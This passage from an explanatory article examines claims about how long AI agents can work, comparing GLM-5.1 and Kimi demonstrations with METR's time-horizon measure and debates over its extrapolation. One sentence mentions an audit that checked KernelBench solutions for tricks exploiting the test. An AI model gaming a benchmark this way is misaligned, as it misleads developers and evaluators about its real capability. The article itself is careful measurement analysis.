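Zhipu compared this with the previous best, 3,547 queries a second, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But as The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* explains, Opus's score came from a standard test of 50 rounds, while GLM-5.1 had unlimited attempts. The result shows that GLM-5.1 could find large improvements beyond 50 rounds, but not that it was six times as good as Opus 4.6, or better at all, because Opus didn't have unlimited attempts too. Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.1*, uses a different baseline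 and puts the gain at 6.9 times the "initial production version".

A second test, KernelBench Level 3, was fairer. In it, a model rewrites machine-learning code to run faster on a graphics chip, with a limit of 1,200 tool-use turns on each of 50 problems. Opus 4.6 averaged a speedup of 4.2 times, GLM-5.1 3.6 times, Opus 4.5 2.8 times and the older GLM-5 2.6 times. Zhipu also plotted the speedup against the number of calls. GLM-5 levelled off early, while GLM-5.1 was still improving after 1,000 turns. The plot is the best evidence for any of the claims about long runs, because it shows what the later calls added. It supports Zhipu's claim to have improved on GLM-5, but Opus 4.6 was ahead and was also still improving at the end.

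Both tasks suit long runs unusually well because the model can measure its program after every change and undo any change that made it worse, so a mistake wastes one iteration rather than the whole run. A BrowseComp agent gets no score until it has answered. The thousands of calls used to tune a program therefore can't be compared directly with the hundreds used to search. Zhipu acknowledges part of this when it lists the problems still to solve, which include reliable self-assessment on tasks without a numerical measure and staying coherent over thousands of calls.

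In Zhipu's third demonstration, GLM-5.1 built a Linux-style desktop as a web application over eight hours. That task has no such measure, so Zhipu ran the model in a loop that made it review its work after each round and decide what was missing. Some of the persistence therefore came from the program around the model. The loop resembles the budget forcing that Zeng and colleagues used on GLM-4.5.

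Even Zhipu's figures don't all use the same unit. Lou, one of the company's leaders, wrote on X that agents could manage about 20 steps at the end of 2025 and that GLM-5.1 could manage 1,700. But Moonshot had already claimed 200–300 calls by the end of that year, and Zhipu's own database run had more than 6,000. Lou may have meant typical reliable runs in one case and a maximum in the other, but Lou doesn't define a step in the post.

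Zhipu ran all three demonstrations itself, and The Decoder found no independent evaluations at the time of release. VentureBeat mentions an independent audit that checked the KernelBench solutions for tricks that exploit the test, but doesn't name the auditor. Gertlabs, which runs its own model tests, commented on Hacker News that GLM-5.1's single-attempt results impressed it more than the model's work as an agent. Gertlabs was still adding samples, so its comment is only weak evidence that the long-run abilities might not carry over to other tasks.

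### Hours, missions and reviews

Call counts soon became less prominent. Z.ai's documentation already leads with "up to 8 hours" of work on one task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, from July 2026, also describes its kernel optimisation test in hours. Each model had an identical sandbox and up to 24 hours to work on four tasks optimising kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Kimi K3 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

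An equal time limit allows a better comparison than Zhipu's database test, but hours are still an imperfect measure of how much an agent does. A faster service fits more steps into a day, and Moonshot sells a version of its latest model that runs at two to three times the normal speed. Some long runs also include a lot of waiting. Moonshot's infrastructure team had a K2.6 agent handle monitoring and incident response for five days, and an agent in that job may do little until an alert arrives.

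The amount an agent produces is no better as a measure. According to The Decoder, the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents running GPT-5.2 work on a web browser for a week in early 2026. They wrote more than three million lines of code, but the Software Improvement Group, which assesses software quality, placed the result in the bottom 5% of the systems it had evaluated.

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot chose different units again. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an internal test in which K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking on top of an open-source model of the body, with 402 muscle components. The work took "167 missions and 420 independent reviews". Neither is a standard unit, and a mission could contain five tool calls or five hundred. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds, but by the end it could walk for 11.2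 seconds.

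## How call counts compare with the length of task a model can finish

Calls, hours and missions all describe what an agent did during a run. METR instead measures how hard a task an agent can finish, based on how long human experts need to do the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

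### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes. METR had no usable times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite and relied on an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

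The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

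METR estimated Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at 58 minutes for 50% success and 12 minutes for 80%. These estimates imply a $\beta$ of about 0.61, so each doubling of task length nearly halves the odds of success. The curve predicts that the model would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 22% of four-hour tasks. The 80% figure adds less information than it seems to, because both horizons come from one curve with two parameters. METR (2026) points out that doing better on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve.

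METR describes the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work for two hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. They are faster largely because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go where a person would write a little, test it and look something up. Time horizons can therefore grow while models make fewer calls on a given task.

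### Is a long web search a long task?

METR counts work as one task only if nobody could trivially split it into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. METR also doesn't count searching 10 million words of text for particular details as one long task, since many people could each search a part.

Much of the work on a BrowseComp question is finding and checking candidates, which several agents can do at once. Moonshot's K2.5 swarm and the 32 parallel runs of GLM-4.5 both found more right answers than a single agent did, which suggests that a long BrowseComp run is mostly this kind of search. Some of the work has to be done in order, because a failed candidate can suggest a better query. The steps in the lighthouse question also had to be done in order, but there were only five.

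METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. GLM-5.1's work on the vector database looks more like this, because the model measured each design before making the next change. But the 6,000 calls don't measure the task's length in METR's sense. Someone would have to time database engineers on the same job to find that.

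### Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon

METR added K2 Thinking to its results on 19 November 2025, less than two weeks after the model's release. The estimates come from the table in Wikipedia's *METR* article and are all based on METR's first task suite. The BrowseComp scores are those Moonshot published at the release.

| Model | BrowseComp | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
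| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 58 min | 12 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.1% | 2 h 2 min | 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 2 h 18 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | 2 h 53 min | 32 min |

K2 Thinking had the highest BrowseComp score of the three models with one, but the shortest time horizon of all four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered well under half as many of the search questions but could finish software tasks about twice as long as K2 Thinking could. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in the same month as K2 Thinking, had a horizon three times as long as K2 Thinking's. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the closest horizon to K2 Thinking's, at 56 minutes, and it was nine months older.

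METR ran K2 Thinking through Novita AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. For open models, METR looks for a host that runs them correctly and, because some of its tasks are private, keeps no data. A host can still make a model perform worse, for instance by mishandling the reasoning that K2 Thinking needs returned to it after each call, so METR's figure of 58 minutes may be too low. But K2 Thinking would match GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only if the hosting had cut its horizon to a third of its true length.

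The difference in subject probably explains more. METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a model trained heavily on web search may not be as good at those. The result doesn't refute Moonshot's claim about 200–300 calls, but anyone who ranked these models by their advertised call counts would have misjudged how much software work each could do.

The estimates in the table also can't be compared with newer ones, because METR moved to a second suite in January 2026. METR (2026) reports that the new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 53 minutes on the first suite to 3 hours 57 minutes on the second. Wikipedia's table has no figure for K2 Thinking on the second suite.

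### How errors add up over a run

A simple calculation shows why a developer might want to advertise long runs. If every step must succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a run of 23 steps, the average for Kimi-Researcher, would succeed 79% of the time, compared with the 5% calculated earlier for 300 steps. To have a 50% chance of success, a 300-step run needs a success rate of about 99.77% per step, and a 4,000-step run needs about 99.98%.

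Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps $H_s$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. The second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

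The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of its steps but corrects nine in ten of them before they ruin the run. The share of steps that ruin the run falls to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 300 steps rises from 5% to 74%. Xu and colleagues describe several systems built to correct mistakes. One of them, Reflexion, stores lessons from failed attempts as text and uses them in later attempts.

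Error rates also differ between tasks, which affects predictions for longer runs even if the agent never corrects its mistakes. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all tasks and 98% on the other half would finish 80% of 23-step runs and 37% of 300-step runs. Someone who saw only the 80% and assumed one error rate for all tasks would predict 6% at 300 steps.

METR's results fit this mixture better than a single error rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only 3% of the time. Most of the failures therefore came from tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do, rather than from occasional slips in a long chain of steps.

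The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a half-life, meaning a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, and concluded in 2026 that the risk instead falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't support the later conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with different constant risks can produce the same curve. Repeated runs are more informative. If the risk were constant, four attempts at a one-hour task would all succeed as often as one attempt at a four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes in a row would be four times shorter than the ordinary one. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

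The shortfall could mean that the risk rises during a task, or that human time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for a model. Zhao's estimates for five leading models on the first suite are also evidence against a constant or falling risk, but they rest on assumptions that the data can't verify. On the second suite, the answer depends on how METR got the human times. Zhao says researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

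### Tests that control the number of steps

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a task and kept everything else fixed. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers counted each lookup and addition as a step, although the models made no tool calls.

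All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of this group, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs still correct by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so $p^n$ overestimated the success rate here.

To find out why, the researchers made up histories with a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, because of the length alone. The more errors they put in, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it also occurred in larger models.

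Models that reason before they answer could carry out far more steps within one turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning completed fewer than four. This supports Moonshot's decision to have K2 Thinking reason between calls. But a step count means little without knowing what the steps are. GPT-5 could do more than 2,000 lookups and additions in a row, while its time horizon on software tasks was between two and four hours.

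*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested long runs with real tool calls. Agents had to work out hidden rules by experiment in three invented settings: a grid of symbols that change the player's score and energy, a machine that transforms strings of letters, and a laboratory for breeding alien organisms with three sets of genes. The abstract gives an average of more than 400 calls for the heaviest version, but in the paper's table only GLM-4.5 in the genetics laboratory exceeds 400, with 433. Runs in the standard version averaged more than 60 calls.

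People scored higher than all five models, including GLM-4.5 and the earlier Kimi K2. When the researchers raised the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five, the agents made more calls and their scores fell.

The researchers also compared runs with a fixed number of experiments and runs in which the agent could decide when to stop. In the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 went from 71 calls to 12 when it could choose, and its score rose slightly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about four points in both the genetics laboratory and the grid. Luo and colleagues take that as a sign that the fixed number had been too low, but their table shows Gemini making fewer calls in both settings when it could choose. But on the letter strings, Qwen3-235B made a quarter as many calls and lost more than six points. The loose relation between calls and scores matches the results on web search,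 though all these models date from 2025 or before and later ones may well do better.

### Two trend lines

Moonshot's own figures seem to show very fast growth. Kimi-Researcher's runs went past 50 steps in June 2025, K2 Thinking's figure was 300 in November, and K2.6 made 4,000 calls in April 2026. That is an 80-fold rise in ten months, or a doubling about every 1.6 months. If that rate continued, a run in April 2027 would have more than 700,000 calls.

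But the line joins three different things: the length some runs reached during training, a step limit, and one demonstration. The first two are measured in steps and the third in calls. If the line ends instead with K2.6's other long coding run, which had about 1,000 calls, the doubling time rises to 2.3 months. Step limits on search tests were 300 in both November and April, so they show no growth.

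METR defines time horizon the same way for every model. Its original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the second suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. This is much slower than the 1.6-month doubling time for call counts, but a doubled time horizon means that models finish tasks that take people twice as long, while a doubled call count may mean only that the developer allowed a longer run.

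By early 2026 the suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in the fit lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

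METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

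This weakness matters especially in long runs. GLM-5.1 had a number to guide its work on the database, but an agent choosing a research direction has no such number, and making more tool calls won't produce one.

### Disputes over time horizons

METR's measure also has problems. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed its results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. K2 Thinking's 80% horizon of 12 minutes falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, where small differences in ability can produce large differences in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

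The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how this uncertainty affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. K2 Thinking's 58-minute horizon could then be anywhere from 25 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. The same error would shift GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon in the same direction, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

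Extrapolation is less well supported. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the data about equally well, and they give similar estimates for the past but sharply different forecasts. The same analysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam's projection is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

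Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR did not measure it, and critics have objected to the derivation. They have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal at 80% success. If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length. If a tenth are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest.

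Even so, METR agrees with part of Naam's case. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and it found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It also describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. An agent can therefore have a long time horizon on METR's tasks and a much shorter one in an office. This caution applies even more to the long tool-call runs, because Moonshot and Zhipu chose the tasks themselves and nobody has timed people on them.
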